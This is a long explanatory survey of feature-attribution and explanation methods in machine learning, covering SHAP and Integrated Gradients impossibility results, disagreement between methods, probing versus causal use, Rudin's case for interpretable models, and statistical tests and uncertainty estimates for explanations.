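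Even a reader who accounts for whether the baseline is above or below x can't reliably infer from the attribution whether increasing x would raise or lower the output. With the baseline at 3, going down to 1 raised the output, which correctly suggests that going up from 1 would lower it. With a baseline of −3, the attribution is again +8, and the output rises by an average of 2 per unit between −3 and 1, but the slope at 1 is still −2.

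*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no way of reading the attribution can reliably avoid this problem. The proof covers any sufficiently rich class of models and any method with two properties that SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have.

1. **Completeness.** The attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline.
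2. **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.
3. **Richness.** The class includes models that behave in any way we care about near x and are piecewise linear further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The baseline also has to include some values outside the neighbourhood of x.

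Now consider a model that depends only on feature j, through a function f_j. The first two properties fix its attribution:

$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_j(X_j)\bigr]$$

where X_j is drawn from the baseline. Richness lets us choose any behaviour near x and then bend the function further away until φ_j is any number we like. For example, let g(x) = 2x + 1 up to x = 1.5, and then let g fall in a straight line to −5 at x = 3. At x = 1 the output is 3, just as for 4 − x², and with a baseline of 3 the attribution is again +8. But g has a slope of +2 at x = 1, while 4 − x² has a slope of −2.

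Bilodeau and colleagues express the consequence as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the output rises with the feature near x, and the alternative is that it falls. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a type II error is failing to reject a false one (their text swaps the two names). Specificity is 1 minus the type I error rate, and sensitivity is 1 minus the type II error rate. They calculate each for the least favourable model.

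Someone who sees only the attribution must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability p for both of the models above. The specificity is therefore at most 1 − p and the sensitivity at most p, which gives

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin toss that ignores the model achieves a sum of exactly 1. The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the output of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which do have both properties. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as showing that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once, which is a different claim.

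People do make such inferences. In a study of cancer trials cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. The loan model shows why this doesn't follow, since both features got zero when the applicant was compared with another refused applicant.

### How much does a worst-case result matter?

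The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model in a rich class, but attributions might be more informative for networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They trained ten networks on each and took 20 test cases. For each case, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. They then checked whether attributions could predict two things: whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

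SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed close to random guessing on the images.

The results on the direction of change depend partly on how Bilodeau and colleagues read the attributions. They predicted that raising a feature would help if its attribution was above a threshold. Even for a linear model, the sign of a marginal Shapley value depends partly on whether the person's value for that feature is above or below average. The rule would therefore do about as badly on a linear model, even though someone who knew the average could work out the feature's weight exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because other researchers read attributions this way. Their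 experiment is good evidence against that practice, but weaker evidence that the attributions contain no useful information.

They also prove that for the models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and x = 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time for a range of baselines. This family is too simple for the main theorem to apply.

Their remedy is to ask the model directly. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, run the model at n random values of that feature near x and see whether the output ever changes. If the output can change at a rate of at most L, the feature varies over a range δ, and the smallest change worth detecting is ε, this test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

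$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^{n}$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten features. Simple questions can take far fewer. The loan applicant can check whether a higher income alone would be enough with one run, at an income of 60 and a debt of 30.

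Gradients, anchors and counterfactuals have similar limits. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts with all the models that a reader considers possible and that give the observed output at x. It defines an explanation as informative if it can rule out some pattern of outputs on a random sample of other inputs. A gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a tiny wiggle at x can give the function any gradient. It becomes informative if the reader knows that the model's slope is bounded and can't change too quickly. Marginal Shapley values are informative for decision trees of limited depth, but not for those of unlimited depth.

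What an applicant learns from an anchor or a counterfactual depends on what the bank can guarantee. If "income below 50" leads to refusal without exception, the applicant learns what happens to everyone with such an income. If the bank guarantees that an income of 50 and a debt of 20 is the closest successful application, the applicant learns that the model refuses every application closer to their own. Most software searches for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the closest. The applicant then learns the output for only one other input, unless they know that the model is simple. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of uninformative explanations remains uninformative when combined.

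Their strict standard counts only what a reader can rule out with certainty. By it, an anchor with 95% precision is uninformative for very deep trees, though the applicant can still learn from it that the model would refuse 19 in 20 of the people who fit the rule. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to future work and accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging.

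### Disagreement in practice

Data scientists often get conflicting explanations when they run several methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Almost all used more than one method: 22 did so almost always, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They were concerned when explanations differed in the most important features, their order or their signs, but not when the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

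Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network trained on the COMPAS reoffending data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their 11 most important words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were whole regions, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

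We should expect some of this disagreement because the methods answer different questions. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two methods measure contributions, which also depend on how far the feature's value is from a baseline. The pattern was less clear for the news stories, where all the gradient-based methods gave fairly similar results.

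Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners to see how they choose between conflicting ones. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option, and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. Their most common reasons were that one method had better theory or was more recent, that its explanation matched their intuition, and that LIME and SHAP are the usual choices for tabular data. One participant did give a reason based on the question being asked, objecting that a gradient holds only "very locally".

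Choosing the explanation that matches intuition is risky, because people often want an explanation to find out whether the model is doing something unexpected. Of the fourteen participants who said they encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. Measures of faithfulness can also disagree, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces this to explanations whose claims are left unspecified.

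*GRANITE* (2026) counts a difference between explanations as disagreement only if the methods address the same kind of question, for example if both are local. It attributes the remaining differences to links between features and to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) accepts that methods measure different things and concludes that testing only one method is not enough to call a model's explanations stable.

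*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes the more drastic step of training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This could help if it produces simpler models, but agreement alone doesn't make an explanation relevant. The gradient and the Shapley values could agree perfectly about a loan model trained this way, and the applicant might still not know what to change.

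### Do attributions have a clear meaning?

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) argues that an explanation can lack a clear interpretation, which is a more basic problem than people choosing the wrong method. The paper compares an explanation to a statistic such as the mean. The mean reduces a large dataset to one number, and an explanation reduces a complicated function to a few numbers. Anyone can invent a statistic, but it has an interpretation only if it captures an intuitive idea and the connection between the two is clear.

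By this test, counterfactuals and anchors do well. A counterfactual shows what would have to change to get a different output, and this clearly applies to only one person. Feature attribution methods are supposed to show which features are important, but Bordt and colleagues argue that they can't all be capturing the same idea of importance, because their results differ so much. They contrast this with computability, which several mathematicians formalised independently, using definitions that turned out to be equivalent.

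They don't expect benchmarks to fix this. Nobody would choose between the mean and the median by testing them on a collection of datasets, since each is useful for different purposes and people know what those are. They also recommend using a direct measure where one exists, such as a fairness measure to find out whether a model is fair, instead of trying to infer the answer from an attribution.

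One reply is that the disagreement shows only that "important" is ambiguous. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because the methods make different choices about what counts as absent, what to compare with and which inputs count as nearby. Given these choices, each number has a definite meaning. In the loan example, the −0.5 for income is the change in output when income switches from 60 to 30, averaged over both orders of switching the inputs.

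Lundberg and Lee could also cite their proof that only Shapley values have certain desirable properties. Bordt and colleagues accept arguments of this form in principle. But those properties concern how to divide credit, so the proof doesn't show that the applicant needs a division of credit.

These replies show that attributions are well defined, but Bordt and colleagues ask for more than that. An average over the orders in which features are switched is precise, but few refused applicants would need it. It is more useful to a developer who wants to summarise how a model's outputs differ from a baseline.

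Bordt and colleagues also question the view that a machine's explanation should work like a person's account of their own behaviour and so support broad aims such as trust. They consider the resemblance superficial and doubt that any single statistic could capture something so broad.

### Information that a network contains but doesn't use

Methods that examine a network's internals have a similar problem. A probe shows what information the network encodes, but an auditor worried about age discrimination wants to know what information it uses. Suppose the bank's network stores each applicant's age in one unit, and no later unit takes input from it. A probe could recover the age perfectly, yet changing that unit would never change a decision.

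Networks often encode information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences with about 80% accuracy, both for these networks and for networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of this information came from the ready-made word representations the networks started with.

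A more direct way to find out whether a network uses some information is to remove it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They trained a probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations, and deleted the direction the probe relied on. They repeated this until new probes did hardly better than guessing the most common label. They then tested how well BERT predicted words from what was left. Its accuracy before any deletion was 94%. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

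| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the most common label | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing part-of-speech information greatly reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting words, but removing information about where phrases start did not. Across six properties, a small sample, the probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much accuracy BERT lost when the property was removed. The information was also removed at BERT's last layer, so BERT may have used phrase starts in earlier layers. When the word to be predicted was hidden from BERT, as it usually is in training, removing phrase starts did reduce accuracy slightly,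 from 57.7% to 56.9%.

Probes can also miss information that affects the model's output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image model to count simple shapes and then copied activations from one image's run into another's. In the middle layers, copying the activations for a single shape could change the count, even though probes recovered the count poorly from those activations. In the final layers, probes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the same activations had no effect.

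Similar gaps appear in language models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which a model had chosen the wrong answer from a set of candidates. A probe on the last layer still found the right answer in 74% of these cases, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects whether the language model Gemma 2 is processing a true statement. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into patterns, then ranked the patterns by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only about 12% of the top patterns were on both lists. Over five repetitions with different samples, removing the patterns that ranked highly on both lists reversed about 10% of the model's answers. Removing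 the same number that ranked highly only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing random patterns reversed 1%. The probe was therefore picking up some of what the model used, but how closely a pattern matched the probe was a poor guide to whether the model used it.

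## Can a simplified explanation still explain?

A surrogate is useful because it is simpler than the black box, but some critics argue that this simplicity is bound to make it wrong. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the best-known version of this argument. If a surrogate matched the black box on every input, people could use the surrogate and discard the black box. If the black box is still needed, the surrogate must differ from it on some inputs, and its explanations of the black box's outputs on those inputs are wrong.

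Rudin adds that a surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that people can't trust an explanation if they can't tell whether it is correct. This is too pessimistic about errors where the surrogate's output differs from the model's. Anyone who can run the model can compare the two outputs for the case at hand and discard the explanation if they differ.

More seriously, a surrogate can match a model's predictions while relying on different features. Rudin points out that most models for predicting reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race, a surrogate could closely match the predictions with a rule based on race. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and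 may not depend on race except through its correlations with age and criminal history. Rudin would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

Even a surrogate that uses the right features and always reaches the right decision can mislead. The bank's loan model requires an income of at least 50 and a debt of at most 20. A linear surrogate fitted to the four possible combinations of these conditions, weighted equally, gives a score of −0.25 plus 0.5 for each condition the applicant meets.

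| Income condition met | Debt condition met | Model's output | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | −0.25 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.25 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.75 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the surrogate always makes the same decision as the model. But an applicant who meets neither condition could take the weight of 0.5 to mean that a higher income would get them halfway to a loan, when a higher income alone would not change the decision.

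Rudin's first argument also doesn't apply to every post-hoc explanation, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "You would have got the loan with an income of 50 and a debt of 20" is exactly true of the bank's model, although it leaves out almost everything else about it. An incomplete explanation may still leave out what the reader needs. For example, Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same.

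### Models that people can read

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends models that people can understand without a separate explanation. One example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
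4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County in Florida, this list has similar error rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS found it by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f\text{ misclassifies case }i\bigr]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

where size(f) is the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem in general, but CORELS solved it for these data in under a minute.

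Rudin also expects that accurate simple models often exist, because a finite dataset usually leaves many models with nearly the best accuracy. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but models that people could read directly performed as well as the black boxes. For images, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities to choose a label. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on.

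This is a strong case against using a black box for data like the Broward County records, where the features already mean something to people, but it is weaker for language. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) agrees with much of Rudin's criticism but objects that "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree".

Leonelli proposes keeping the language model and moving the reasoning into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them. For a benefits claim, the language model would extract facts such as income and employment status, the network would calculate whether the person is eligible, and a language model would put the result into words. The claimant could challenge a particular link in the network. The proposal is still a design, and Leonelli says that translating between text and the network's variables is an unsolved problem.

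People can also draw wrong conclusions about the world from a readable model. Haufe and colleagues point out that people can misread simple models in the same ways as post-hoc explanations. Their suppressor example is a simple linear model, f = X₁ + X₂. A reader could see that X₂ has a weight of 1 and wrongly conclude that it is associated with the target.

### When is a false explanation good enough?

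Some philosophers reply to Rudin that science is full of false explanations that work. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature on the assumption that its particles don't interact. Real particles do, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects the result. Physicists can even calculate how much the assumption matters, by adding correction terms:

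$$\frac{PV}{nRT}=1+B\,\frac{n}{V}+C\Bigl(\frac{n}{V}\Bigr)^2+\dots$$

B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. When the gas is thin, n/V is small and the corrections almost vanish. The false assumption is therefore useful, because people learn from it that they can ignore the interactions.

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) discusses Fleisher's argument that LIME works in the same way. Its linear model is false of a neural network, but it is simple and highlights the features that made a difference to the decision. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez accepts that surrogates are always false and proposes dropping the word "explanation". The goal would be understanding, judged by how successfully someone can use the system, and a surrogate only has to be "true enough" for that.

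The gas law shows that a simplified explanation can help, but it doesn't show that LIME's simplifications are harmless. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a model that the Dutch health institute built in 2021 to track nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed the assumption. Both models contain a deliberate falsehood, but the Dutch one distorted something that affected the answer people wanted.

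On the theory of idealisation that Sullivan adopts, scientists may distort only what makes no difference to the result they are explaining. Sullivan considers three ways to test whether an explanation e of a black box b meets this standard:

- **Map:** the two give the same output for every input, so e(x) = b(x) for all x.
- **Elimination:** removing any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the black box's decision unchanged.
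- **Probability:** one of the other two rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

LIME and SHAP fail the first test. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which even the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often did worse. Sullivan knows of no experiment that directly applies the elimination test, but doubts that the two methods would pass it reliably, because other researchers have built models for which LIME and SHAP miss the most important feature.

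The elimination test is the most useful of the three for a single decision, and anchors come close to applying it. The anchor "income below 50" leaves out debt, which makes no difference to that refusal. Ribeiro and colleagues required 95% precision, which is a probabilistic version of the same test.

Shapley values can be a misleading simplification. Suppose a loan model uses two features, and both get a Shapley value of zero when a refused applicant is compared with another refused applicant. Changing both features could still get the applicant the loan. The zeros are correct for that comparison, and do harm only if the applicant takes them to mean that neither feature matters. Whether a simplification is harmless therefore depends on the question someone is using it to answer.

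### Do explanations come with their limits?

A chemist who uses the ideal gas law knows that it fails at high pressure. LIME's weights apply only near the input, but the list of weights doesn't show how near. LIME can measure how well its linear model fits the variants it was trained on, and a poor fit is a useful warning, but a good fit doesn't show how far the applicant's income could change before the weights stopped applying.

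The reader of a SHAP explanation needs to know which cases served as the comparison and how the calculation filled in missing features, but a list of Shapley values shows neither. Because the values add up to the right total, the list can look more complete than it is.

Sullivan argues that this matters more for explanations of AI than for physics, because people who use the gas law generally know where it departs from the truth. A loan applicant or a patient usually doesn't know how an explanation was simplified, so a mathematically sound simplification can still fail if its presentation misleads them. Sullivan suggests asking users what they think an explanation is for and where it stops applying. Tekkesinoglu (2026) similarly argues in *When Explanations Deceive* that explanations can deceive people without anyone intending it.

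Counterfactuals have this problem too. Their defenders say that counterfactuals can't be false because they come from the black box itself. Sullivan replies that someone still has to select a few from a large number, and that the selection treats some changes as more relevant than others. The counterfactuals that best explain a refusal may not be the most useful for advising the applicant what to do next.

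### A source of hypotheses

Scientists may need less from an explanation because they can check its suggestions in other ways. Sullivan (2022) argued that people can learn about the world from a model without fully understanding how it works. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) reports that Sullivan sees the main obstacle as "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models. For example, an opaque model can suggest how a disease might arise, but scientists need evidence about the disease to say how it actually arises.

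Oh gives the example of Klein and colleagues, who trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue and used several explanation methods to see what the models relied on. Research on the disease has centred on beta cells, but the best model focused on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures. The explanations also led the researchers to measure the distance between fat cells and islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells in the pancreas. After controlling for age, sex and body mass index, they found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes.

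This is a good use of post-hoc explanations because the finding about fat cells rests on measured distances, which would stand even if the explanations had misrepresented the model. For the same reason, the finding is not evidence that the explanations were faithful. A difference in distance also doesn't establish that fat cells contribute to the disease.

Oh calls the general principle "bounded factivity", meaning that an explanation should be true within limits that its users acknowledge. Oh admits that the paper relies mainly on one case study and doesn't turn the principle into measurable criteria.

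Oh also argues that Rudin's readable models simplify the world just as a surrogate simplifies a black box. That is true, but it matters less to someone contesting a decision. The rule list may be wrong about who will reoffend, but that person can still see exactly how it reached its prediction. Similarly, reducing link uncertainty would help Dr Jill find out what causes Jack's disease, but it wouldn't show an auditor whether COMPAS uses race.

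### The defence in medicine

Doctors have to act on individual outputs, often without time for further research. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that approximate explanations can still help them. It cites a study in which radiologists identified lung lesions in chest X-rays 4.7 percentage points more accurately with saliency maps than with the black box's output alone. With the maps, they were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

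This is evidence that the maps were useful in that setting, which is what a hospital most needs to know. It is weaker evidence that they helped anyone understand the model, because a map could improve a diagnosis just by getting the radiologist to look again at the right part of the X-ray. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge studies in which explanations increased people's uncritical reliance on a system or worsened the joint performance of people and AI.

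They also argue that medicine already relies on imperfect explanations, because human experts often can't describe how they reached a judgement, and the explanations they give are often biased. This comparison is a fair objection to demanding perfection, but it doesn't show that a particular explanation is reliable enough to act on.

One of their own examples shows why the real reason can matter. A manager rejects an improvement to the organisation's technical infrastructure, citing a lack of money, but is really worried about how the change would affect the manager's role. Lack of money may be a good justification, but finding the money wouldn't change the decision. Similarly, an applicant who follows a false explanation of a loan refusal could waste effort.

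Hatherley and colleagues recommend combining post-hoc explanations with information about how the system was built, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. That information would cover some of the limits that LIME and SHAP leave out. They don't claim that post-hoc explanations solve the black-box problem.

### Language models built to be interpretable

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply Rudin's approach to language models. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters. Just before the output, it passes its internal state through a layer of concepts, such as "sports" or "formal tone". The score for each possible next piece of text y is then an exact sum:

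$$\ell_y=\sum_c\phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts don't account for. The team used other language models to build a library of more than 33,000 concepts and label the training text with them. Steerling was also trained to fill in masked words, so masking a word to measure its importance doesn't create the kind of unfamiliar input Hooker and Mentch warned about.

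Madsen and colleagues define a faithful attribution relative to a stated set of interventions, such as masking a word or turning a concept down. It has to meet two conditions:

1. **Agreement.** The attribution predicts how much each intervention changes the output, to within a stated tolerance ξ. If the predicted change is Δ̂ℓ_y and the actual change is Δℓ_y, then |Δℓ_y − Δ̂ℓ_y| ≤ ξ.
2. **Validity.** The model's training covered the altered states that the interventions produce.

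For a model to count as inherently interpretable, the concepts must also be part of the computation that produces the output, their descriptions must be accurate, and the concepts together must account for at least a stated share of the prediction.

These definitions require specifying which changes the attribution covers and how large its error may be, limits that a list of LIME weights lacks. The agreement condition is not restricted to specially built models, so researchers could also use it to test a post-hoc explanation. Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary training does not guarantee that such an explanation would pass.

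Their guarantee is narrower than the word "interpretable" may suggest, and they say that it doesn't make the whole model understandable. The sum shows how much "sports" contributed to a word, but a large, opaque network still determines how strongly "sports" is present. A concept can also carry information that its label leaves out, as in their example, where "sports" also encodes gender. The attribution would correctly predict the effect of turning the concept down, but an auditor who read only the label wouldn't know that gender was involved.

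The concept layer appears to reduce performance only modestly. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found a small, fixed drop in performance. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison can't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of less training, so the first experiment is better evidence.

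## What would count as a severe test of an explanation?

Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition limits how far a predicted change may be from the actual one, so an explanation can fail it. But passing a check is weak evidence for an explanation if a wrong one would probably have passed too. Watson's second criticism is that most explanation methods come with no estimate of how often wrong explanations pass.

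Watson takes the remedy from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. According to her severity principle, we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has survived a test that would probably have exposed its flaws, if it had any. Watson states this in terms of statistical tests, which are used to decide whether to reject a hypothesis H₀ in favour of an alternative H₁. The probability of a type I error (rejecting a true H₀) is α, and the probability of a type II error (keeping H₀ when H₁ is true) is β. The test's sensitivity, also called its power, is 1 − β.

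The test computes a number d that measures how badly the data disagree with H₀, and it rejects H₀ if d reaches a critical value c_α. For Watson, H₀ passes a severe test if two conditions hold:

1. The data do not disagree with H₀ enough to reject it, so d < c_α.
2. If H₁ were true, d would have reached c_α with a probability of at least 1 − β.

A very small experiment can easily meet the first condition, because it would seldom detect anything. The second condition rules out such experiments.

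Suppose someone claims that Jack's age does not matter near his record x, but changing it would in fact alter the software's diagnosis at 5% of nearby points. Dr Jill picks 20 nearby points at random and changes the age at each one. The probability that she sees no change in the diagnosis is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the false claim has a good chance of passing the test. To bring that probability below 0.05, she needs at least 59 queries. She cannot make a type I error, because if age did not matter near x, no query would show a change.

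If 59 queries produce no change, Dr Jill has good evidence that age matters at fewer than 5% of nearby points, but they don't establish that it never matters. If age mattered at only 1% of nearby points, all 59 queries would miss it with probability 0.55, and she would need 299 queries to bring that probability below 0.05. The 5% claim is definite only once she has said which points count as nearby and how she picks them.

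### Errors that popular methods don't report

Watson gives two examples of how explanations mislead when nobody tests them severely. The first is that a local explanation seldom comes with a statement of how local it is. Take f(x) = x³ − x at the input x = 0, and fit a straight line by least squares over the window from −a to a. The slope of the line is

$$\frac{\int_{-a}^{a}x\,(x^3-x)\,dx}{\int_{-a}^{a}x^2\,dx}=\frac{3a^2}{5}-1$$

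| Window | Slope of the line | Share of the variation in f that the line accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.85 | 99% |
| −1 to 1 | −0.40 | 70% |
| −1.29 to 1.29 | 0.00 | 0% |
| −2 to 2 | +1.40 | 64% |

Depending on the window size, a feature can therefore get a negative, positive or zero weight for the same model and input. More samples would not change this, since each slope in the table is exact for its window. Watson suggests examining how each weight and its standard error vary with window size, and abandoning a linear explanation if they vary a lot.

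A measure of fit gives some warning in this example, but not always. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares explanations of 120 inputs under different ways of grouping numerical features into bins. LIME's local fit stayed almost constant even where its attributions differed. With five or more bins, the grouping affected LIME no more than repeated runs on the same input varied, so someone comparing two single runs could not have distinguished the effect from noise.

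Watson's second example is correlated features. In an ordinary regression on two features with correlation ρ, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be without the correlation. At ρ = 0.9 the standard error is 2.3 times as large, so a reader can see that the data are barely enough to separate the effects of the two features. LIME and SHAP normally don't report this uncertainty. Watson worries that a lender could discriminate by race and persuade an auditor that the model relies on postcode instead.

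Adding standard errors to LIME would not fully solve this. LIME removes features independently of one another, so they are nearly uncorrelated in its samples, and the standard errors would stay small even if the features are closely correlated among real people. Small standard errors are reasonable for a question about the model but misleading for one about the world.

### Guarantees about a model's outputs

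Some methods do carry error rates, as Watson acknowledges. Anchors come closest to a severe test of a single explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues require that a rule A satisfy

$$P\bigl(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

where prec(A) is the rule's precision and δ is the accepted probability of error. For one rule chosen in advance, with τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the arithmetic is the same as for Jack's age. If 59 random variants satisfy the rule and all get the original output, the rule passes, because a rule with a precision below 95% would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. The actual search compares many rules, and a poor one may get lucky, so the algorithm keeps upper and lower bounds on precision and goes on sampling until one of them settles the matter.

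The guarantee holds only for the chosen way of generating variants. For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues kept the patches named in the rule and pasted a different picture over the rest, which they admit is "quite unrealistic". The guarantee also doesn't show that every condition in the rule is needed. In the earlier loan example, "income below 50 and debt above 20" would pass even though either condition alone is enough for a refusal. *A Sea of Words* (2022) proves that, for text, the method can leave a word out of the rule if the word occurs too many times.

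Anchors can also be slow. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) report in *MAnchors* that one explanation can take several hours in some settings. They made the method almost nine times as fast on Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, by storing partial rules and adapting them to new inputs.

For LIME and SHAP, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, replace each single weight with a range. They treat the black box's output for a variant z as a linear function plus an error:

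$$y=\phi^{\top}z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

φ is the list of weights and π_x(z) is the closeness of z to x, so the errors may be larger when z is further from x. Bayes' rule then gives a 95% credible interval for each weight, a range that contains the weight with 95% probability given the model's assumptions. To check the intervals, Slack and colleagues computed them from 100 variants and compared them with weights computed from 10,000. Depending on the data, the LIME intervals contained the weights from the larger sample 91.4% to 97.2% of the time, and the SHAP intervals 87.9% to 98.4%.

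The later weight is still only the best linear fit. Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of variants grows, the interval's width shrinks to zero while the mismatch between the line and the black box remains. For f(x) = x³ − x, two people could get very narrow intervals, one around −0.85 and the other around +1.4. Slack and colleagues' method estimates the mismatch separately, and a reader needs both that estimate and the interval. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many queries. For pictures of the digit 4, the estimated number of extra queries ranged from 200 to 20,000 at the higher levels of certainty.

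CXPlain trains a second model to produce the attributions. According to *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022), it estimates how much the attributions vary by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation on random resamples of the data.

Many readers care less about the numbers than about which features come first. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether a ranking would survive further sampling. In the simplest case, with n samples for each feature, feature i ranks reliably above feature j if

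$$\frac{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}{\sqrt{(s_i^2+s_j^2)/n}}>z_{1-\alpha/2}$$

where s_i and s_j are the standard deviations of the samples and z is 1.96 for α = 0.05. If two Shapley values differ by 0.02 and both standard deviations are 0.1, this takes about 190 samples per feature. A difference of 0.01 would take about 770.

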